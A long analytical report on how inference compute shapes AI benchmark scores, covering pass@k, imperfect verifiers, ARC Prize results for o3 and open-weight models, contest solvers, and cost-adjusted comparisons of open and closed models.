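Best-of-n selection also starts with many samples, but a verifier chooses which one to submit. The verifier might be a set of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs, or another language model.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

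pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts (its pass@50). Testers don't know the true success rate, so they draw N samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k samples is right, but a system that has to submit one answer must also pick out the right one. Pass@k is therefore the score the system would get with a perfect verifier. In the second voting example, where the right answer appears in 20% of samples, pass@100 is almost 100%, but the vote succeeds only about 2% of the time.

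*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between producing a right answer and choosing it, using the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When an answer was chosen by voting or by a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, another open-weight model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the successful attempts were picked out by the same tests that graded the benchmark, and a programmer with a new bug seldom has such tests.

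Picking the answer that an imperfect judge scores highest can become less accurate as the number of samples grows, because a larger set contains more odd answers that the judge overrates. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives this explanation for why one scoring method lost accuracy with more samples.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied verifiers that accept some wrong answers. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p and the verifier always accepts correct samples. Let q be the probability that a sample is wrong but gets accepted anyway. A system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something is right with probability

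p / (p + q).

With p = 10% and q = 5%, that is 67%, and drawing more samples cannot raise it. The weaker model therefore cannot match a stronger one that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

To see how often this happens, Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks. They kept the solutions that passed a limited set of tests and ran them on a much larger hidden set. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the first set and failed the second. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

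Stroebl and colleagues also looked at cases where a wrong program is worse than no program. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. A model usually solves easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Without a penalty for wrong programs, the score levels off with more attempts instead of falling. Proof checkers don't have this problem because they never accept an invalid proof, but most work has no equivalent way to check answers.

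### Tree search and teams of agents

In tree search, a model proposes several next steps and an evaluator scores the unfinished solutions they lead to. The system continues from the promising ones and returns the best complete solution it finds. Dropping bad approaches early saves computation, but if the evaluator scores a good early step too low, the search may drop the only approach that would have worked. Board games suit this method because the rules define the legal moves and the winner. A written argument has no short list of next moves and is hard to judge when half finished. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that extra inference does not guarantee gains, which depend on the task and on the method of search or verification.

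Some of the cleanest measurements are in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and let them search trees of between 1 and 512 positions. Each network's strength rose along an S-curve as the tree grew, eventually levelling off. A network with ten times more training needed only about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. For language models, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more inference. It also reports that models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference compute. A developer can therefore make up for some missing training with inference, but inference has to increase by a larger factor than training was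 cut, and the gains eventually level off.

In a team of agents, one model divides a large task into parts, gives them to copies of itself or to other models, and combines their results. Some agents may check the others' work. Teams suit tasks with independent parts, such as searching many documents. They work less well when each step depends on the last, because an agent may lack information that another has found, and one agent's mistake can spread to the others' work.

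*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of the same choice by comparing one long attempt with several shorter, independent attempts on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model had to change files or run programs over many steps.

Checking also has limits when the agents are copies of one model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A different model may catch more of those mistakes, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting another model overrule the majority vote could improve a weaker model's results, but its comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

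### Why scores rise with the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on AIME rising from around 20% to around 80% as inference compute grows a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 30 percentage points.

For repeated sampling, the formula for pass@k explains this. On any one problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, so the score should shoot up and then stop. But a benchmark contains problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a quarter of them have a success rate of 10% per sample, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Pass@k then looks like this:

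| Samples | 10% problems | 1% problems | 0.1% problems | 0.01% problems | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lets a model solve the next group of problems, which adds about 25 points to its score in the middle of the range. The curve flattens at both ends, giving it an S shape.

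Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the average pass@k rises this slowly. Its negative logarithm falls in proportion to k^−b if and, under mild assumptions, only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The slow rise comes from a tail of problems that the model almost never solves. In one experiment on getting models to break their safety rules, every prompt succeeded on one model within the sampling budget, so there was no such tail and the average rose much faster.

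Nobody has derived the same law for longer chains of thought. One guess is that the explanation is similar, and that some problems need a few hundred tokens of work while others need hundreds of thousands.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis can mislead readers about progress, because each equal gain in score multiplies the cost. o1's curve looks much like the curves from plain repeated sampling, so the shape alone doesn't show that o1 uses a more sophisticated method. Ord suggests comparing whole curves over the same range of costs and looking for a steeper slope or a higher plateau.

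### What recent measurements show

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured such curves for six closed models released between May 2025 and March 2026. For each benchmark, they compared the score at the largest budget testers typically allow with the score at a larger budget. The last column below shows their average gains converted to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
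|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small only because the budget grew by about a third. HealthBench scores barely changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

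The scoring behind these curves is also lenient in the same way as pass@k, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and, on most of the benchmarks, got full credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they didn't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the models that got no feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

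Newer models gained more from large compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off fairly early, while most of their successors were still improving at higher budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between an older model and a newer one.

### Who pays for the extra compute

A developer can spread the cost of training over every later answer. If training costs $100 million and users ask a billion questions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each answer; at ten billion questions, it adds one cent. But an answer that needs a dollar's worth of inference costs that dollar however many people ask. Ord writes that such costs "can't be made up in volume", and expects them to keep growing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimated from OpenAI's charts that 100 times more inference improves scores as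 much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, developers will soon be unable to afford enough extra training, and most further gains must come from longer and more expensive answers.

Epoch AI replied that the 10,000 figure is based on little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better training methods can also change the slope considerably.

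A different objection is that expensive answers can be worth their cost as training data. In January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that frontier models might cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. The writer Gwern replied that such models are useful mainly for producing training data, rather than for deployment. A developer can let a model search for a long time, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. That model can then find similar answers with much less searching. The cost of the long searches becomes a training cost, which the developer can spread over all its users.

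The networks in Jones's Hex experiment learned this way, by playing against themselves using tree search, which produced better games than they could have played unaided. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Gwern, who recommended the paper, called search "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". On this view, developers use search mainly to make a better model, which then starts its own search from a higher level.

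Gwern was trying to reconstruct what OpenAI's staff believed, and suspected that the method might raise benchmark scores once and then stop producing gains. The method also needs a verifier to recognise good answers. A game of Hex has a clear winner, but in much other work the verifier makes mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that the wrong answers it accepts will end up in the training data.

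Prices since then support part of Gwern's argument. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, partly because developers train cheaper models on the reasoning of stronger ones. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

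Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) argues that compute use can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. A model that uses ten times as much compute on a task that takes a person ten times as long has not become less efficient.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly talking about different costs. The price of a fixed ability falls quickly, while the newest abilities stay expensive because developers keep moving on to harder tasks. An open-weight developer trying to match o3's fixed score benefits from the falling price, but to keep up with the frontier it needs users who can pay for long answers at today's prices. Even for a fixed score, a large difference in cost takes years to disappear. A thousandfold difference would take about five years at the fourfold annual decline that Ord assumed in January 2025, and between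 three and just over four years at Epoch AI's faster rates.

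## What the ARC results show about compute budgets

When ARC Prize tested o3 on its puzzles, it published the number of samples and tokens behind each score, which few testers do. Readers can use these figures to estimate how much of o3's record score came from its compute budget and how much from better training.

### The puzzles, the test sets and the limits

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one or more test grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to the test grid. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours. In this small invented example, 0 is an empty cell:

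```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
0 3 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      2 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 3 0      6 0 0  →  6 0 0      0 0 4  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     6 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

In both demonstrations, the coloured cell fills the column below it, so the rows of the answer are 2 0 0, 2 0 4 and 2 0 4. Real puzzles have harder rules and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A solver may submit two answers for each test grid, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous.

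ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, came out in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each: public, semi-private and private. Testing a closed model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers created the semi-private set for such tests to keep the private puzzles secret. ARC Prize (2025) tested more than 400 people on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make the three sets equally hard and to confirm that at least two people could solve each puzzle.

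Scores on the private set decide an annual contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. ARC Prize offered a grand prize for a score of 85%, and winners had to publish their code. Solvers run for at most 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 chips, without internet access, which rules out closed models. That much computing costs about $50 for 240 hidden puzzles (the semi-private and private sets together), or 21 cents per puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, can generate about 21 million tokens within these limits, or 62,000 for each test grid. ARC Prize also keeps a leaderboard that admits closed models, with a limit of $10,000 per run when it tested o3.

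### What 172 times the compute bought

OpenAI chose two settings for the December 2024 test, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on ARC-AGI-1:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
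| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

In the smaller run on the semi-private puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. Samples in the larger run were almost exactly as long, so o3 made more attempts at each puzzle but didn't think longer in any of them. Under the contest's limits, a 27-billion-parameter model can write not much more than this in total for each test grid.

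According to ARC Prize, the larger run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, or about 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, which is about 1.6 points per doubling and 5 per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues later measured a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 points per tenfold increase. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle.

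The extra samples look more useful if we count the puzzles left unsolved. They cut that share roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set. The token counts for the public set don't quite match the listed sample counts, though. The larger run used 9.5 billion tokens, only 86 times the smaller run's 111 million, so its samples must have been shorter than the smaller run's, or there were fewer of them than the table lists.

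ARC Prize's report doesn't explain how OpenAI reduced 1,024 samples to two answers. A majority vote would have been easy, since a program can check whether two grids are identical. Chollet guessed that an evaluator guided the search, which is also possible. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so OpenAI must have run many samples at once.

### Three prices for one test

ARC Prize has priced the test three times. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, and the original figure of $6,677 for the public puzzles at 6 samples, which Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out, works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro. These are the costs per semi-private puzzle at each price:

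| Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,400 |
| About $600 (March 2025) | $200 | $34,000 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

All three figures are retail prices of OpenAI models multiplied by a token count, and OpenAI's own costs could have been quite different. ARC Prize still lists the public puzzles at $167 each for 6 samples, so it seems to have missed that row in its last revision. The $22 in the earlier table comes from applying the $80 price to that row too.

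Estimates of how fast reasoning has become cheaper depend on which price is used for o3. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares o3's $200 per puzzle with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% for $0.49 per puzzle eleven months later, a 400-fold fall in price. At o3's revised price of $27, the fall is about 55-fold. The March price would also have put the 6-sample run at about $20,000, twice the limit under which ARC Prize had ranked it first.

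### Where the rest of o3's score came from

o1-pro scored about 50% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 with 1,024 samples scored 37.5 points more. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 accounts for 11.8 of those points, slightly less than a third. If the slope of 1.6 points per doubling also holds below 6 samples, o3 would have scored about 72% with a single sample, so repeated sampling explains perhaps 16 points. The remaining 22 or so must come from the model itself, including whatever it gained from writing longer chains of thought than o1-pro. ARC Prize's comparison has no token count for o1-pro, so the two can't be separated.

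Before reasoning models arrived, larger base models raised ARC scores only slightly, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Chollet concluded that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's score with any amount of extra compute. The scores support his conclusion for single answers, but the comparison did not test GPT-4 with a thousand attempts.

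o3 had also practised. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. In o3's defence, the training set exists for this purpose, contestants use it too, and the semi-private puzzles have rules of their own. But practice makes the comparison with earlier models less fair if OpenAI had not trained those on the puzzles in the same way.

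Experiments with tiny models show that a model can learn a lot from training on ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles, using one gaming card for an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation set. However, that network also trained on the demonstrations from the puzzles it was tested on, and as far as anyone knows, o3 did not. A model that already reasons well may also have less to learn from practice. The result makes it plausible that o3 benefited a lot from training on ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much.

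Later models may have had the same help. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. ARC Prize believes that models are overfitting to its first two benchmarks, scoring higher than their general ability would justify, but it cannot tell whether developers intend this.

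Large grids are another possible source of the improvement. Suppose a model has inferred the rule and fills in each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It completes a 10-by-10 grid correctly 90% of the time, but a 30-by-30 grid only 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41). At 99.99% per cell, it completes the larger grid correctly 91% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore gain many points without inferring more rules. Voting would help here too, because random errors rarely occur in the same cell twice. ARC Prize published o3's attempts on the public puzzles and asked outsiders what distinguished the unsolved ones, beyond simple measures such as grid size and number of colours.

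However, careful copying can't have been enough. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, and ARC Prize estimated from partial results that o3 would score about 4% on it with 6 samples, and 15–20% with very high compute costing thousands of dollars per puzzle. Its puzzles combine interacting rules or use rules that change with context, and reasoning models of the time failed on these even when they could apply a single rule consistently. A 20-fold drop between two tests of the same format suggests that o3's high score depended on how familiar or simple the rules of ARC-AGI-1 were.

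The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the December version. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53% at the medium one, and ARC Prize measured less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both settings. There is no official score for the high setting. The Decoder reported that the model left many tasks unfinished at that setting and tended to answer the easier ones, so a score based only on its answers would have been too high. Because both the model and the budget had changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53%.

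The winner of the 2024 contest, a specialised open solver by a team called the ARChitects, had already scored 53.5% on the private puzzles at 25 cents per puzzle. Many contest entries combined had reached 81%, more than o3 scored with 6 samples. If specialised solvers count, open systems had matched part of o3's ARC result before OpenAI announced it.

### Open-weight models from R1 to late 2026

General-purpose open-weight models started with much lower scores. R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.3% on ARC-AGI-2, at 8 cents per puzzle. The table combines ARC Prize's R1 scores with those in its *Results*, which lists models released since June 2026. It also includes two closed models for comparison.

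| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 15.8% | 0.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 94.5% | 60.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31 July 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 August 2026 | 90.5% | 61.3% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 91.0% | 65.8% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
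| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (update) | 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| *Claude Fable 5 (closed)* | 9 June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| *GPT-6.2 Astra (closed)* | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Qwen3.8-27B has exactly the score that o3 needed 1,024 samples to reach, and it is small enough to run on the contest's hardware.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Kimi K3 cost $0.77 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $1.59 on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026). ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports costs of 2 cents and 4 cents for a model that did slightly better on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, and 19 months later DeepSeek scored 89% at 2 cents, more than 200,000 times cheaper. This overstates the drop in cost, because o3's last 12 percentage points were so expensive. Compared with o3's 6-sample run, the drop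 is about 1,300-fold, still far faster than the five- to tenfold a year that Epoch AI estimates for AI in general. Training on ARC-like puzzles may explain part of the difference, so ARC prices are a poor guide to the cost of other kinds of work.

Budget still matters a great deal for some open-weight models. ARC Prize ran both at three effort settings, which control how long a model reasons:

| Setting | Kimi K3, ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, ARC-AGI-2 |
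|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.4% | 46.0% |
| High | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 60.4% | 61.4% |

With the same weights, Kimi K3 gains 48 points between the lowest and highest effort settings, while DeepSeek gains only 15. DeepSeek is far ahead at low effort, but the two are level at maximum effort. More reasoning can also be wasted. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

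### How far behind open-weight models are on ARC

An open-weight model had matched o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by 27 July 2026, when Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights. That is 19 months after OpenAI announced o3. Another open-weight model may have done so earlier, since ARC Prize's list begins in June. Closed models also took a long time to match o3. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 87.5% in November 2025, at most about eight months before the first open-weight model did.

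ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models, many of which score 98.5%, so ARC-AGI-2 is the better test of the current lag. The highest ARC-AGI-2 score from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba is DeepSeek's 78.1%. In early December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, and by 9 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%. A closed model must have passed 78.1% between those dates, so DeepSeek's model was 130 to 316 days behind when it was released, or four to ten months.

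By 5 December 2026 the lag had grown to at least 179 days, about twice the 93 days that Raschka measured on a general index that week. The difference may shrink once ARC Prize tests more models, because its list doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on Raschka's index. But a longer lag would also be consistent with the LessWrong study, which found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks.

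On ARC-AGI-3, an open-weight model could trail closed models by little more than three months and still score more than 90 points below the best of them. The test consists of games with no instructions or stated goal, and the score depends on how efficiently a model plays. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.6 had a score of 7.8% on 9 July, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 5.8% a hundred days later. By then the best closed models scored close to 100%.

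Some of those points come from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and stores its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A second version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for GPT-5.6. A low score for an open-weight model may therefore reflect weak supporting software as well as a weak model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a test that cost $26,000.

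### Small specialised solvers and the grand prize

The contest has produced solvers that do well on ARC for very little money, though most can do nothing else. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each. Its team trained a model on many artificial puzzles, and the model adjusted its weights to each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering. NVARC also used parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. On its own, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, almost three times R1's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

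In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that is not a neural network and instead searches for short rules that reproduce the demonstrations. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

Unlike most real work, an ARC puzzle gives such systems a partial verifier that takes little compute to run. A program that fails to reproduce a demonstration is certainly wrong, so a solver can discard it and try again. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. That is more than 4 points per doubling of cost, compared with 1.6 for o3's extra samples. The two figures come from different puzzles and models, but they suggest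 that extra compute raises scores more when a system can test its ideas and revise them.

By the 2026 contest, general open-weight models had become good enough to replace many of the specialised networks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its weights would need 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 chips have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed parts of the model, stored most of the rest at 3 bits per number, and trained the compressed version to make up for the lost performance. Several copies then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. The system scored 87.2% on the semi-private puzzles within the 12-hour limit.

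On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, while the winning score a year earlier was 24% on the same hardware. Better open-weight models and better methods added 67 points at a fixed budget. That is several times what o3 gained on the easier test by using 172 times as much compute. Contestants had a year to tailor their systems to ARC, so a general-purpose model would not improve as much on other tasks.

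Chen's score also shortens the lag on ARC. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the equally hard semi-private set on 9 July, 116 days before the contest's deadline. The best open solver was about five months behind if the lag is measured to the announcement of the results instead.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC grand prize. Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% shared a $150,000 bonus, and that Chen received roughly $450,000 in all, including a paper award. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires a score of 100%. Tufa Labs won that track with 72.6%, under a limit of one chip and nine hours. Its mid-year entry ran on Qwen 3.6 27B. ARC Prize reported the team's finding that the model played worse with hand-built tools than when it wrote its own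 code.

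## Open and closed models compared at the same inference budget

Most of the lags described so far come from comparing one score for a closed model with one score for an open-weight model. But a model's score depends on how much the tester spends on each question, so the gap between two models depends on the budget used for each.

### Two ways to measure the same gap

In a hypothetical example, a closed model scores 60% on a test at $1 per task and 70% at $10. An open-weight model scores 50% and 60% at the same costs. The open-weight model is 10 points behind at equal cost, and reaching 60% costs ten times as much with it as with the closed model. Testing the closed model at $10 per task and the open-weight model at $1 would show a gap of 20 points, while swapping those budgets would show no gap.

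Suppose both models' scores rise by b points with every tenfold increase in spending, and the open-weight model is g points behind at equal cost. To match the closed model's original score, it needs 10^(g/b) times the budget. In the example, g and b are both 10, so the factor is 10. On a test where tenfold spending adds only 6 points, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, closing a 10-point gap would take about 46 times the budget. If the open-weight model's score levels off below the closed model's, no budget is large enough.

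An equal budget can mean equal tokens, equal spending or equal computation. Token counts don't reflect the extra computation a larger model needs per token. Prices include the seller's profit or loss. Developers of closed models seldom say how large their models are, so outsiders mostly have to compare tokens or prices.

### The olympiad prize experiment

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize runs contests on Kaggle in which open models attempt 50 hard mathematics problems on limited hardware. In March 2025, its organizers and OpenAI tested a preview version of o3 on problems from the second contest. Nitarach reports in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved all 50 with enough compute, while the best Kaggle entry solved 34. The 16-problem gap reflects differences in budget as well as in the models, because the Kaggle entries had to finish within a fixed time.

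The third contest, in 2026, shows how much the budget matters for an open-weight model. Entrants had one Nvidia H100 chip for five hours to solve 50 problems, or six minutes per problem. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is 30 cents per problem. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, so guessing was almost useless. Nitarach entered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without further training, had it make eight attempts at each problem and chose each answer by weighted vote. The model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. The top score on the public leaderboard was 46.

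The organisers also tested the same model with more attempts. On the private problems, at least one of 20 attempts was right for about 45.5 problems out of 50, and at least one of 100 for about 49. An open-weight model could therefore find nearly all the answers, but a contestant had to choose one answer per problem. Nitarach attributes the shortfall to voting. Some of it must also come from using eight attempts instead of 20, and the two figures come from different sets of problems.

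More attempts didn't help when the total time stayed the same. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 31 problems with eight attempts each but only 26 with 32, because each attempt had less time. None of Nitarach's 23 experiments with prompts, sampling settings and similar changes reliably beat the original setup. Switching to the larger model solved eight more problems.

Luck affected the ranking too. Entrants received the problems one at a time in random order and had to decide how long to spend on each without seeing the rest. Nakago (2026), a contestant, estimates in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that if 200 teams submitted the same erratic solver, about four would score 45. Nobody reached the 47 needed for the top prize. Because of luck, the best score is a generous measure of what open models could do on that hardware, and Nitarach's average of 39.3 is a fairer one for an unmodified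 model.

### Whether low token prices survive longer answers

Hosts usually charge less per token for open-weight models, but a model that uses three times as many tokens at a third of the price per token costs the same. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared how many tokens different models use to answer the same questions. Providers of most closed models hide the chains of thought, so Nous Research counted the tokens that users pay for.

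Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was largest on questions that need no reasoning, such as naming the capital of Australia, where Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. On mathematics and logic, open-weight models used less than twice as many. Closed models' shorter answers often made up for their higher token prices on the simple questions, but on mathematics the models with the highest token prices usually cost the most.

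These figures come from a small set of fairly easy questions, because Nous Research left out problems that might need more than 30,000 tokens. They also vary widely among open-weight models. On one problem about apples on trees, DeepSeek's updated R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b needed 268. Long answers therefore result from how a developer trains a model, not from publishing the weights.

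By 2026, testers were measuring the cost of whole tasks. The table below combines Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* with its October results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, all on the same version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 46 | $0.82 |
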